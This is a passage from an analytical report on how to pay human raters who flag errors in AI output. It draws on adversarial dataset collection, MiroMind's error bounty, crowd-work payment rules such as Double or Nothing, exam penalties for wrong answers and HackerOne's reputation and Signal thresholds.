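| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

The researchers used a stronger model in each round. Between the first and third rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell by only about a fifth, from 11.4 to 8.9 per 100 examples. The share of claims that are confirmed can therefore drop because real errors are rarer, even if the writers are as careful as before. Anyone who judges raters by their share of upheld flags has to allow for this when the AI system improves.

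The payment rule may also have encouraged some weak claims that the model was wrong. A writer could stop as soon as the model disagreed with the intended label, even if no one later confirmed that label. Otherwise the writer had to keep trying, up to five times in the first round and ten in the others. A doubtful example might earn no bonus, but it let the writer finish sooner. Rating schemes can create the same incentive if raters can skip the rest of a long answer once they flag an error.

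Nie and colleagues found that examples with confirmed claims were much more useful for training models than an equal number with unconfirmed claims. In the later rounds, a model trained on unconfirmed examples did no better than random guessing.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform on which researchers run tasks of this kind and have other people verify the examples that fool the model. Pay varies between tasks. The organisers of a hate speech task hired and trained analysts, while others recruited crowd workers. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact terms for a task on the sentiment of sentences. A worker earned $0.30 for a task, with up to ten attempts to fool the model, and another $0.30 if a separate group of people confirmed that the example had fooled it. Potts and colleagues deducted nothing for a failed claim, but temporarily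 barred workers who repeatedly failed to produce a genuine one.

Five people judged every sentence, at 25 cents for ten sentences, so confirmation cost about 12.5 cents a sentence. That is less than half of a 30-cent bonus, but only because judging a sentence takes a few seconds. Kiela and colleagues put the total cost of creating and validating an example at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two similar datasets whose writers did not have to fool a model. They expect the cost to rise as models improve and more attempts fail.

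Confirmation also protected the organisers from a common shortcut. Many workers wrote sentences expressing mixed feelings, such as "I cook my caribbean food and it was okay", which the model could never label correctly because it could only answer positive, negative or neutral. Validators could also choose "mixed". In the training data, a majority chose it for 18% of the sentences, and another 12% had no majority label.

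Some researchers have paid the bonus without waiting for confirmation. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions with answers, plus $0.15 for each question on which the model's answer differed enough from their own. Other workers validated about a fifth of the questions afterwards. Under this rule, a worker who carelessly marks the wrong answer to their own question earns the bonus when the model answers correctly. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), workers earned a bonus only for examples that someone had validated.

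The bonus can also depend on how badly the model fails. *WinoGAViL* (2022) is a game in which players write a cue that links several pictures, trying to make the right pictures easy for people to guess but hard for an AI model. The bonus rose with the player's score, in four steps from 3 cents to 27 cents. A rating scheme could pay more for a dangerous medical error than for a wrong date, but raters and adjudicators would then also have to agree on how serious each error is.

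Writers in these projects choose what to ask the model, so they can keep looking for its weak points, while raters have to judge the answers they are given, many of which may contain no errors. A bonus large enough for a writer who finds an error every few minutes could be far too small for a rater who sees one a day.

### MiroMind's $100 offer

MiroMind, a company with an AI system for research and reasoning, offers paying subscribers in Singapore and most of the United States $100 for each verified error in the system's answers. The offer runs for six months and covers answers to single text prompts in the system's two more rigorous modes.

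The rules in MiroMind's *What counts as a wrong answer* recognise three types of error:

- a factual error, which an authoritative source can disprove
- a reference to a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim
- a reasoning error, where an identifiable faulty step leads to a wrong final answer

A technically true answer that leaves out an important exception also counts as a factual error if the customer says what is missing and why it matters. Opinions, predictions, code and answers to ambiguous prompts don't qualify.

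The customer has to supply the exact prompt, the response, the mistake and the correct answer. A link to an authoritative source is "optional but recommended", and MiroMind encourages people to report an error even if their source is weak, because its reviewers will look for a better one. The reviewers look for a disputed reference in at least two databases, and try at least ten times to reproduce an error before marking a report inconclusive. The customer then has 14 days to add information. The company promises to lean towards the customer in borderline cases, and has no formal appeal process.

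MiroMind states no penalty for a report that fails. It limits each person to $500 a month and $3,000 in total, or five paid errors a month and 30 over the programme, and says the limit "exists to prevent gaming". The cap stops one very successful customer from taking too much of the budget, but it doesn't restrict someone whose reports all fail. The offer page gives the budget as $10 million in one place and $1 million in another. The smaller figure matches the 10,000 payments of $100 that the page also mentions.

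With a bonus this large and no deduction, customers have good reason to report even weak suspicions. MiroMind estimates that the form takes two minutes, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour, so a report is worth filing if it has more than a 0.5% chance of earning the bonus. If the work takes half an hour, the threshold is still only 7.5%. The subscription fee may deter people who would submit reports at random, but the fee is the same for 50 bad reports as for one.

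Weak reports mostly take up reviewers' time. If checking a report takes $10 of staff time and one report in 20 holds up, the company spends $200 on checking for every $100 it pays out. A company that badly wants to know about errors might accept that, but an organiser who pays raters to check thousands of routine answers probably couldn't, and would need a smaller bonus, a deduction or a quick way to dismiss bad reports. MiroMind's terms don't show how many reports succeed.

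### When two raters find the same error

When several people report the same error, the organiser has to decide whom to pay. MiroMind pays only the first person to report each issue, as security bug bounties commonly do, and gives later reporters recognition instead. It also keeps a list of known issues. Paying only the first reporter makes customers compete on speed, although the company describes its programme as having "No competition, no scoring, no ranking".

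Suppose a rater is 60% sure of an error and could settle the question in a few more minutes. The bonus is $4, the deduction is $1 and the demonstration costs 50 cents. Flagging at once is worth $1.50 on average. Checking first is worth $2.10, not counting the extra time, because the rater avoids filing a flag that would fail. But flagging at once becomes the better choice if the chance that someone else will report the error in the meantime is more than about 29%. Without the deduction, a 10% chance is enough. The first-reporter rule therefore encourages raters to flag before checking, and a deduction for rejected flags partly offsets this.

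MiroMind's monthly cap, by contrast, gives customers who have already earned $500 a reason to save the next error for the following month, although they risk someone else reporting it first.

On a panel of raters, the organiser can avoid a race to report first by keeping flags hidden until everyone has finished. If several raters demonstrate the same error, the organiser can split one bonus among them, draw lots for it, or give it to the rater with the best demonstration. This costs no more than paying only the first reporter, and nobody gains by rushing. The organiser could instead pay every finder in full. The table compares the two approaches for five raters and a $4 bonus. It assumes that raters catch errors independently, each with a 20% chance of catching the subtle error and an 80% chance of catching the obvious one.

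| | One bonus per error | Full bonus for every finder |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle error: average cost to the organiser | $2.69 | $4.00 |
| Subtle error: average bonus per finder | $2.69 | $4.00 |
| Obvious error: average cost to the organiser | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| Obvious error: average bonus per finder | $1.00 | $4.00 |

Paying every rater who finds an error is affordable for subtle errors, which few raters catch, but expensive for obvious ones. Splitting a single bonus among the finders saves money, but each share can be too small to make reporting an obvious error worthwhile. If all five raters flag an error and split $4, each gets 80 cents. If demonstrating the error takes $1 worth of effort, each rater would do better to leave it to someone else, and if they all do that, the faulty answer is accepted. The organiser could first ask everyone for a brief flag, then pay one rater to write the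 full demonstration.

Paying every finder the full bonus also gives raters a reason to share a discovery with friends, who can copy the demonstration and collect the same bonus. If the raters work separately, though, duplicates help estimate how many errors there are. Suppose two raters find ten errors each, and five of them are the same. The overlap suggests that there are about 20 errors in total, of which they have found 15. This estimate is usually too low, because both raters tend to notice the easy errors.

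Wen and colleagues largely avoided duplicates by correcting errors between rounds, so later reviewers would not find them again. In adversarial data collection, each writer produces a different example, but many examples can exploit the same weakness. When Potts and colleagues had workers write sentences from scratch, dozens of the sentences attributed an opinion to other people and then denied it, such as "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A rule that pays for each confirmed example would pay as much for the twentieth use of this trick as for the first. Potts and colleagues eventually gave every worker an existing sentence to edit, which produced more varied language.

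An organiser has to decide in advance what counts as the same error. If an AI system misstates a drug dose in 40 answers, paying for each flag makes sense when every answer needs its own label. If the aim is to find faults in the system, one payment may be enough. In either case, a correct duplicate should not count as a rejected flag, since the rater had no way of knowing that someone else had already reported the error.

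## Deductions for wrong answers in crowd work and exams

None of the bonus schemes above takes money from a person whose objection fails. But some crowd work organisers cut a worker's bonus for a wrong answer, and many exam boards subtract marks. Workers and candidates can avoid the loss by leaving a question blank, much as a rater can avoid a deduction by not flagging. Exams provide the best evidence on who leaves questions blank.

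### Paying workers to skip when unsure

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) point out that crowd workers who earn a fixed amount per question have an incentive to guess. They propose adding an "I'm not sure" option and a payment rule that makes it worth using. The organiser bases each worker's bonus only on a few test questions with known answers, which workers can't tell apart from the rest.

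One example has three test questions and a bonus that starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles the bonus, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer cuts it to zero. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents.

In general, let *G* be the number of test questions, *F* the minimum payment, *R* the largest possible bonus and *T* the confidence that the organiser wants workers to have before they answer. Then

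payment = *F* + *R* × *T*ᴳ × (the scores on all *G* test questions multiplied together),

where a correct answer scores 1/*T*, a skipped question scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. In the example *F* is zero and *T* is ½, so the bonus starts at 80 × (½)³ = 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

If a worker thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering multiplies the expected bonus by *p*/*T*, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above *T*. This matches the flagging threshold for a flag that takes no effort to demonstrate. If a right answer doubles a 10-cent bonus and a wrong one removes it, the worker stands to gain or lose 10 cents, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. An organiser who wanted workers to answer only when they were more than 67% sure would raise the bonus by half for each correct answer instead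 of doubling it.

### Why one wrong answer costs the whole bonus

An organiser can also encourage honest skipping with a gentler rule that adds up separate payments for each test question, such as 26.7 cents for a correct answer, 13.3 cents for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold is still 50% and the maximum is still 80 cents, but a wrong answer doesn't reduce the pay earned on other questions.

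| Result on three test questions | Double or Nothing | Adding up |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents | 67 cents |
| Two correct, one wrong | 0 | 53 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Random guesses between two options (average) | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Shah and Zhou want to avoid paying people who answer at random, so they impose a condition called "no free lunch". A worker who answers at least one test question, and answers all of them wrongly apart from any skipped, must receive only the minimum payment. The additive rule breaks this condition because a worker with one wrong answer and two skips still gets 27 cents.

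The condition sounds mild, since it doesn't mention workers who get some answers right and others wrong. But Shah and Zhou prove that Double or Nothing is the only payment that satisfies it and still makes honest skipping the best choice. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* has to be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever happens on the other questions, this means that

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

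Suppose the minimum payment is zero and a worker answers one question wrong and skips the rest. The no-free-lunch condition sets this worker's payment at zero. At the confidence level where answering and skipping should pay the same on average, the expected payment for answering one more question must also be zero. Since payments can't be negative, the worker must get nothing even if that answer is correct. Repeating the argument for the remaining questions shows that one wrong answer must always eliminate the bonus.

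An organiser who wants unsure workers to skip questions cannot impose the slightly stricter condition that anyone with no correct answers gets only the minimum, including people who skip everything. Workers who were unsure of every question would then have nothing to lose by guessing, so the organiser has to pay them something extra to skip.

This all-or-nothing payment would be risky for flags, because an adjudicator's rulings are less reliable than the known answers to test questions. If the adjudicator wrongly rejects 5% of correct flags, a rater who raises ten correct flags has a 40% chance of losing the whole bonus. An organiser who can tolerate paying a little to raters who flag at random would do better to add up bonuses and deductions.

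### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2013, using nine tasks that included recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds, reading licence plates and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a set amount for each correct answer to a test question. Another 35 could skip questions and were paid the Double or Nothing bonus. A third group of 35 could also mark an answer as "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", and had less at stake on the moderately sure ones. Workers completed 945 tasks in all. They had to have finished at least 100 earlier tasks, with at least 95% of their work approved.

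In the bridge task, each worker looked at 21 photographs and earned 3 cents plus a bonus based on three test questions. The ordinary group got 5 cents for each correct test answer. Workers who could skip questions started with a bonus of 5.9 cents, which rose by half with each correct test answer, to a maximum of about 20 cents. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if a worker was at least 67% sure.

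Across the nine tasks, workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and they cost about the same or less. Because skipping also left fewer answers, Shah and Zhou took majority votes among three to eleven workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases, the group that could skip produced fewer wrong results, often no more than half as many.

The experiment changed the payment and added the option to skip at the same time, so it can't show how much the payment contributed. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary. They didn't expect workers to understand the incentives fully after a few minutes, and doubted that moderate changes to the amounts would have made much difference. The improvement in majority votes also doesn't carry over to a scheme in which one objection decides the label. Majority votes improve when unsure workers skip, because better-informed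 workers remain to outvote the rest. But if the only worker who noticed an error is unsure and skips, the error goes unreported.

### Who leaves exam questions blank

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, studied 406 people who answered 20 four-option history questions adapted from practice tests for American college admissions. Everyone earned a point for a right answer and nothing for a skipped one, and 304 of them lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. With this penalty, answering raises the average score if the chance of being right is above 20%. Even a blind guess has a 25% chance, so answering every question would have given the highest average score.

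In Baldiga's experiment, all but one person answered every question when there was no deduction for wrong answers. With the deduction, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. A point was worth only 50 cents, so people who skipped a question were avoiding a loss of about 12 cents, on top of $15 that they received regardless. Baldiga paid them for one randomly chosen part of the experiment, and earnings from that part could not fall below zero.

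Baldiga later made everyone answer all the questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. People got 39% of the questions they had skipped right, nearly twice the 20% they needed to break even. Skipping had lowered their scores by an average of about a quarter of a point per skipped question. In each group she compared, the average stated chance for skipped questions was between 54% and 62%. If raters behaved like this, about two in five of the flags they withheld would be correct.

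Women were no less confident than men when Baldiga took account of whether their answers were right. She also offered everyone 20 gambles with the same gains and losses as the questions but with known odds. Women declined more of these gambles, but their greater caution about risk explained only part of the gap in skipped questions. Among people with similar confidence and attitudes to the gambles, women were still about a third more likely to skip a question. According to the abstract of the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), attitudes to risk explain less than half of the gap.

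Baldiga speculates that some people think doing well means avoiding penalties, while others think it means never admitting that they don't know. Raters might differ in the same way. A rater who finds a rejected flag embarrassing may not flag a possible error even when the deduction is tiny.

The wording of the instructions also affected how many questions people skipped. When Baldiga presented the questions as a college admissions test, the average number skipped under the deduction fell from 2.87 to 1.62, although the payments were equivalent. She thinks the test framing may have reminded people of the standard advice to guess if they can rule out an option. Organisers could similarly tell raters how sure they need to be for a flag to be worthwhile.

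### Evidence from real exams

Chile stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on its national university entrance exam in 2015. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, compared results before and after the change. The gender gap in skipped questions shrank. Women's scores also moved closer to men's, mainly among high performers. This suggests that the deduction had led well-informed candidates to skip questions, even on an exam that affected their university admission. The rule changed for everyone at once, so the evidence comes from comparing different years, but it fits the result of Baldiga's controlled experiment.

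Rewarding people for leaving a question blank has much the same effect on their choice to answer as penalising wrong answers. Iriberri and Rey Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 maths tests in which wrong answers always scored zero. A blank also scored zero on half of the questions but earned a point on the other half, where answering meant giving up that certain point. Women left more questions blank than men when blanks earned a point. An organiser who pays a bonus to raters with no rejected flags creates the same choice, even if the contract includes no deduction.

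The difference between men and women in how many questions they skip varies by setting. In Turkey's university entrance exam, candidates lose a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so a blind guess gains them nothing on average. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that women on the exam's quantitative track skipped more questions than men, but finds no significant difference on the other tracks. Among the quantitative candidates, the gap was larger in maths and on harder questions, while in literature men skipped more. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, also found that women answered fewer questions in a high-stakes professional exam, though the differences varied.

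The evidence shows that people with similar knowledge can respond very differently to the same deduction, and that the subject matter affects who chooses not to answer. An organiser therefore can't assume that women will flag less than men.

### Two raters with the same 40% chance

Suppose two raters each suspect an error, and each has a 40% chance of having their flag upheld. The bonus is $4, the deduction is $1, and demonstrating the error takes effort worth 50 cents. Counting that effort, a rater gains $3.50 if the flag is upheld and loses $1.50 if it is rejected.

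A risk-neutral rater cares only about the average result:

0.4 × $3.50 − 0.6 × $1.50 = $0.50.

That is a gain, so this rater flags. A loss-averse rater minds losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one. If each dollar lost counts double, the calculation becomes

0.4 × $3.50 − 0.6 × 2 × $1.50 = −$0.40,

and this rater stays silent. If each rater meets 50 such answers, the risk-neutral one provides 20 upheld flags and the loss-averse one provides none, although they are equally good at spotting errors. The table shows how far apart their thresholds are.

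| Deduction | Threshold for the risk-neutral rater | Threshold for the loss-averse rater |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5% | 22% |
| $1 | 30% | 46% |
| $4 | 56% | 72% |

Even with no deduction, the loss-averse rater is more reluctant to flag because a rejected flag wastes effort. The $1 deduction widens the gap, and the organiser loses this rater's flags on suspected errors that the rater thinks are 30% to 46% likely to be real. The rater still flags obvious errors, so the missing flags are mostly for errors that are hard to confirm. Which errors are missed also depends on which raters are loss-averse. If the only pharmacist on a panel is loss-averse, doubtful drug doses will get through while bolder colleagues still flag doubtful dates.

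Some people who aren't especially sensitive to losses are still risk-averse: they prefer a steady income to a variable one with the same average. Shah and Zhou think this matters little in crowd work, because each task is worth tens of cents and people do tens or hundreds a day, so their hourly pay soon settles near its average. The argument is reasonable for raters who flag often. Over 100 flags like those in the example, a rater has less than a 2% chance of ending up worse off. Over five flags the chance is 34%, and a rater who sees few errors may raise only five flags in a month.

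Organisers could make the deduction less discouraging by combining bonuses and deductions into one monthly total. A rater who sees a gain of $50 at the end of the month may mind the rejected flags less than one who gets a message about each lost dollar. But this won't help much if raters mind being told they were wrong more than they mind losing the money.

Shah and Zhou also show how to adjust Double or Nothing when the organiser knows workers' attitude to risk. For example, some workers might value a payment at its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good. To keep their threshold at 50%, the 80-cent scheme would have to start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each correct answer. A risk-neutral worker would then answer when only 25% sure, so no single bonus gives both kinds of worker the same threshold.

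### The case for a deduction

A deduction makes raters take account of the adjudicator's time. Suppose an adjudicator earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each flag, and every real error caught is worth $5 to the organiser. A flag with probability *p* of being right is then worth 5*p* dollars on average and costs $1 of the adjudicator's time plus 50 cents of the rater's, so it is worth raising if *p* is above 30%. A risk-neutral rater who gets a $4 bonus for each correct flag and a $1 deduction for each wrong one has the same threshold.

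At least when adjudicators are accurate, the deduction for a wrong flag should equal the cost of judging a flag, and the bonus for a correct one should equal the value of catching the error minus that cost. A fee for each report would also cover adjudicators' time, but successful raters would pay it too unless they got it back.

By the same rule, a deduction is a mistake when raters already flag less than the organiser wants. If catching an error is worth $50, the organiser should want raters to flag anything with more than a 3% chance of being right. With a $4 bonus, raters won't flag anything with less than a 12.5% chance, even if there is no deduction for rejected flags. Any deduction would discourage more of the flags that the organiser wants.

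Deductions also encourage raters to check their suspicions. Suppose the risk-neutral rater from the example thinks there is a 40% chance of an error and could find out by looking up a source. Without a deduction, flagging immediately is worth $1.10 on average. Looking it up first is worth $1.40, before subtracting the value of the time the lookup takes, because the rater writes a demonstration only if the error is real. The check is therefore worth 30 cents, or 72 seconds of the rater's time at $15 an hour. With a $1 deduction, flagging immediately is worth 50 cents, so the check is worth 90 cents, or more than three and a half minutes.

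Exam candidates facing a deduction can only guess or leave a blank when they don't know the answer, but raters can often look it up. The loss-averse rater, who would otherwise earn nothing from a suspected error, gains from any conclusive check that takes less than about five and a half minutes. Deductions therefore do less harm when raters have a source document to check than when they have to rely on judgement.

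### Mistaken rulings and the limits on deducting pay

The case for deductions weakens when adjudicators make mistakes. Suppose they uphold only 70% of correct flags and the deduction is $4. A risk-neutral rater who is certain of an error will still flag it, because they need only a 56% chance of being upheld. A loss-averse rater who needs a 72% chance won't. Checking the output more carefully wouldn't help, since the rater is already certain of the error and fears a wrong ruling.

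Organisers may also have nothing to deduct from. Shah and Zhou note that crowd-work platforms let organisers pay workers but not impose penalties, which is why the minimum payment in their scheme can't go below zero. In their experiments, workers kept a small fixed payment even when one wrong answer wiped out the bonus. If an organiser can take deductions only from bonuses already earned, a new rater loses nothing for a first rejected flag, while a useful rater with $20 of bonuses loses the full dollar.

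People who fake demonstrations can avoid deductions by opening a new account for each flag, so that they never have a balance to deduct from.

An organiser can work around the limit by giving raters a starting bonus and taking deductions from it. The first 10 cents in Double or Nothing are such a bonus. Shah and Zhou's impossibility result also shows why this payment is hard to avoid, because people who earn nothing by not answering have no reason not to guess. But a rater who approves everything keeps the full bonus, so giving 100 raters $5 each costs up to $500 even if nobody finds an error.

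A modest deduction can be a lot of money for a poorly paid rater. One dollar is four minutes' pay at $15 an hour and 20 minutes' pay at $3 an hour. The bonus is also worth more to the lower-paid rater, so a risk-neutral one would not flag less. But a rater who needs the week's pay for rent may be unable to risk five rejections in a row, some of which may be the adjudicator's fault, even if the flags would pay off over a year.

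### Blank answers and silent approvals

An exam board can see when a candidate leaves a question blank. It gives no mark for the blank and doesn't record it as a correct answer. In Double or Nothing, Shah and Zhou suggest that the organiser use skipped questions to estimate how hard each question is, and pass the difficult ones to an expert or to more workers.

Organisers usually record an unflagged AI output as approved. Suppose raters leave 50 answers unflagged even though they think each has a 40% chance of being wrong. About 20 contain errors, but the organiser can't tell from the records which answers the raters doubted. If the raters had been able to mark them as "unsure", a second person could have found the 20 errors by checking those 50 answers. Finding as many in an unsorted batch with a 10% error rate would require checking about 200.

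A lower error rate among submitted answers is a good sign in crowd work but can be misleading in a flagging scheme. If a deduction raises the share of flags that are upheld, raters may have become more careful, or they may have stopped flagging outputs they were unsure about. The organiser has to check some unflagged outputs to find out which.

Exams that give credit for partial knowledge suggest another way to deal with doubt. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong instead of choosing one answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares this with ordinary deductions and reports that it reduced the percentage of students who left at least one question blank by an average of 28.3%. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* finds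 no disadvantage for women in exams that combine deductions with partial credit. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, describes a study in which women outscored men when people earned money for their answers and could split each answer among several options according to how sure they were.

A rating scheme could offer a similar choice. Instead of raising the full flag, with its $4 bonus and $1 deduction, a rater could raise a tentative flag by pointing to the doubtful sentence and briefly saying why. Suppose this takes 10 cents' worth of effort, earns $1 if the adjudicator confirms the error and costs nothing if not. If the chance of an error seems to be 40%, the risk-neutral rater still prefers the full flag, which is worth 50 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for the tentative one. The loss-averse rater, who would have stayed silent, now gains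 by raising a tentative flag.

Tentative flags would take little effort to raise, so adjudicators would probably receive more weak ones. With a $1 bonus, a baseless flag that succeeds one time in ten earns ten cents on average, which is only just worth the effort of writing it. The adjudicator would also have to do some of the work that a full demonstration would have saved, and the organiser would need to account for that time when setting the smaller bonus.

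## Accuracy thresholds and rate limits on bug bounty platforms

Companies that run bug bounties invite strangers to look for security holes. They can't penalise newcomers by deducting money, because newcomers haven't earned any yet. Instead, if someone keeps sending invalid reports, the company limits how many they can send or blocks them from reporting.

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside hunters for each vulnerability they find in its software. The hunter sends a report, ideally with a proof of concept, which is code or a set of steps that shows the attack working. The company's security staff, or a team at the platform that runs the programme, then decide whether the vulnerability is real. One upheld report is enough to establish a vulnerability, even if many other hunters found nothing. This closely resembles a rating scheme that pays a bonus for each demonstrated error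 and deducts nothing for a rejected flag.

However, a rater who flags nothing is taken to have approved the output, which isn't true of a hunter who reports nothing. Bounties are also much larger than raters' bonuses. GitHub, which hosts software projects, pays $250 to $10,000 in its public programme, depending on severity (GitHub, 2026).

### HackerOne's points and Signal

HackerOne runs bug bounties for many companies and keeps one record for each hunter across all of them. Everyone starts with 100 reputation points. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists the points that hunters gain or lose when a programme closes a report, including these:

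| Result of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted as a real vulnerability | +7 |
| Duplicate of a real vulnerability that was not yet public | +2 |
| Informative (useful, but needing no fix) | 0 |
| Withdrawn by the hunter | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a vulnerability that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. Hunters with high reputations become eligible for private programmes. Hunters whose reputation drops may be allowed to send fewer reports in a given period.

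The point total is a lenient test, because a successful report with the smallest bounty earns 17 points and a failed one usually loses 5. A hunter therefore gains points on average from any report with more than a 23% chance of success, and someone who sends hundreds of weak reports can build up a respectable score.

HackerOne calculates Signal, a hunter's average number of reputation points per report, excluding bounty points. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two hunters who each have 141 reputation points but have Signals of 4.6 and 2.09. The average excludes duplicates, informative reports and reports that the hunter withdrew, and is calculated only for hunters with more than three closed reports.

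Each company can set a minimum Signal, calculated over the past 365 days. If every counted report earns +7 when valid and −5 otherwise, a hunter with a share *a* of valid reports has a Signal of 7*a* − 5(1 − *a*), or 12*a* − 5. A minimum Signal therefore sets a minimum share of valid reports. The table converts some of the settings in HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* to that share.

| Minimum Signal | HackerOne's guidance | Share of counted reports that must be valid |
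|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Excludes only consistently negative records | 33% |
| 0.0 | Long-standing default for most programmes | 42% |
| 1.0 | Formerly called "Strict" | 50% |
| 3.0 | Noticeably fewer hunters can report freely | 67% |
| 7.0 | The highest possible setting | 100% |

The standard is a little looser in practice, because informative reports don't count toward Signal. A hunter with five valid reports and twenty informative ones has a perfect Signal of 7, although the programme's staff had to read all twenty-five.

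Hunters below a company's minimum can still send trial reports. Each hunter has three, shared across all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. If any of the hunter's reports is valid, the allowance returns to three. A duplicate of a valid report that was not yet public restores one. A hunter who uses all three without success has to wait 90 days. A company can also limit each hunter to one or two trial reports open with it at a time.

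HackerOne combines an accuracy threshold with a quota. Its Rate Limiter originally capped reports according to reputation alone. When the company introduced minimum Signals in 2016, it changed the Rate Limiter to give trial reports to people below the minimum, as HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* explains.

### How many reports are invalid

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents a model of bug bounties that starts from the large number of worthless reports. On Bugcrowd, 34.5% of submissions to public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform began trying in earnest to reduce it, and about 25% afterwards.

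Laszka and colleagues attribute the fall to minimum Signals and the Rate Limiter. But HackerOne's launch announcement put the invalid share at 28% before the new rules took effect, and said that earlier measures had already cut it by about half. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, from 2015, breaks down part of that earlier fall:

| | Fixed vulnerabilities | Other accurate reports | Invalid |
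|---|---|---|---|
| Before reputation points | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| After reputation points | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| After basic rate limits | 23% | 41% | 36% |

Most of the improvement in these figures came after HackerOne began scoring hunters but before it limited anyone's reports. Hunters may have responded to having a visible record, or the mix of hunters and programmes may have changed as the platform grew. HackerOne had no comparison group to help distinguish between these explanations.

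The shares also don't show whether hunters sent fewer valid reports. If 47 of every 100 reports were valid at first and that number stayed the same, invalid reports must have fallen by 43% for the valid share to reach 61%. If valid reports fell by a fifth, invalid reports must have fallen by 55% to produce the same share. Organisers need the counts as well as the percentages to tell whether a threshold reduces the number of valid reports.

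In 2016, a tenth of HackerOne's hunters produced half of the invalid reports, which makes limits based on a person's record more attractive than a rule that burdens everyone. Invitation-only programmes go further by admitting only hunters with strong records. In 2015, 85% of the reports they received were accurate, compared with 53% in public programmes. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Bug Bounty Platform Openness*, found that public programmes on Bugcrowd attracted more participants, while private ones tended to receive better submissions.

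AI tools have since made reports much easier to write. According to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026), HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, exploitable vulnerabilities, a share that Rice says held steady as volume grew. The other 75% presumably include duplicates and informative reports as well as invalid ones, so they are not directly comparable with the 25% of reports that were invalid in 2016. The closest older figure to the 2026 valid share is probably the 23% of reports that led to a fix in 2015, which suggests that the share of useful reports has changed little.

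Report volume kept rising, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 130% higher than a year before, according to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026). Lee writes that the balance of good and bad reports is improving but gives no percentage. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) cites HackerOne research in which 49% of reports from autonomous AI agents were valid. That rate was better than the platform's average, though the agents did best on surface-level flaws.

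### Why hunters send reports they haven't checked

In the model of Laszka and colleagues, a hunter divides their time between looking for possible vulnerabilities and validating them. In *t* hours of looking, the hunter finds *D* possible vulnerabilities, of which a share Φ are real. The hunter then spends *v* hours validating *I* of them, which always reveals whether each one is real. Both activities have diminishing returns, partly because a sensible hunter validates the easy cases first.

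The hunter reports every vulnerability that they have confirmed, plus everything they haven't checked. That makes Φ*D* valid reports and (1 − Φ)(*D* − *I*) invalid ones. If the bounty is *b* and an hour of the hunter's time is worth *W*, the hunter's gain is

*b*Φ*D* − *W*(*t* + *v*).

Hunters who earn money only for valid reports, and lose nothing for invalid ones, spend no time validating. Validation time *v* only lowers their payoff, because checking a discovery can't make it real, and a hunter who reports a real one without checking still collects the bounty.

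Suppose a hunter finds 100 possible vulnerabilities, of which 20 are real. The hunter earns 20 bounties whether or not they check the findings before reporting them. Checking takes the hunter more time, but it would spare the company from reading 80 worthless reports. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because it only encourages the hunter to find more things to report.

### What an accuracy threshold changes

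Now suppose the company accepts reports only from hunters whose share of valid reports is at least α. The hunter has to satisfy

Φ*D* / [*D* − (1 − Φ)*I*] ≥ α.

The denominator is the total number of reports, which is the number of discoveries minus the false ones that validation has removed. Since validation takes time, the hunter does just enough to meet the threshold. Solving for the share of discoveries to validate gives

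*I* / *D* = (α − Φ) / [α(1 − Φ)].

If 20% of discoveries are real and at least 50% of reports must be valid, the hunter needs to validate 75% of discoveries (0.3 / 0.4). Out of 100 discoveries, the hunter validates 75, confirms 15 and discards 60. The 25 unchecked ones contain 5 real vulnerabilities and 20 false ones. The hunter submits these with the 15 confirmed ones, so 20 of the 40 reports are valid.

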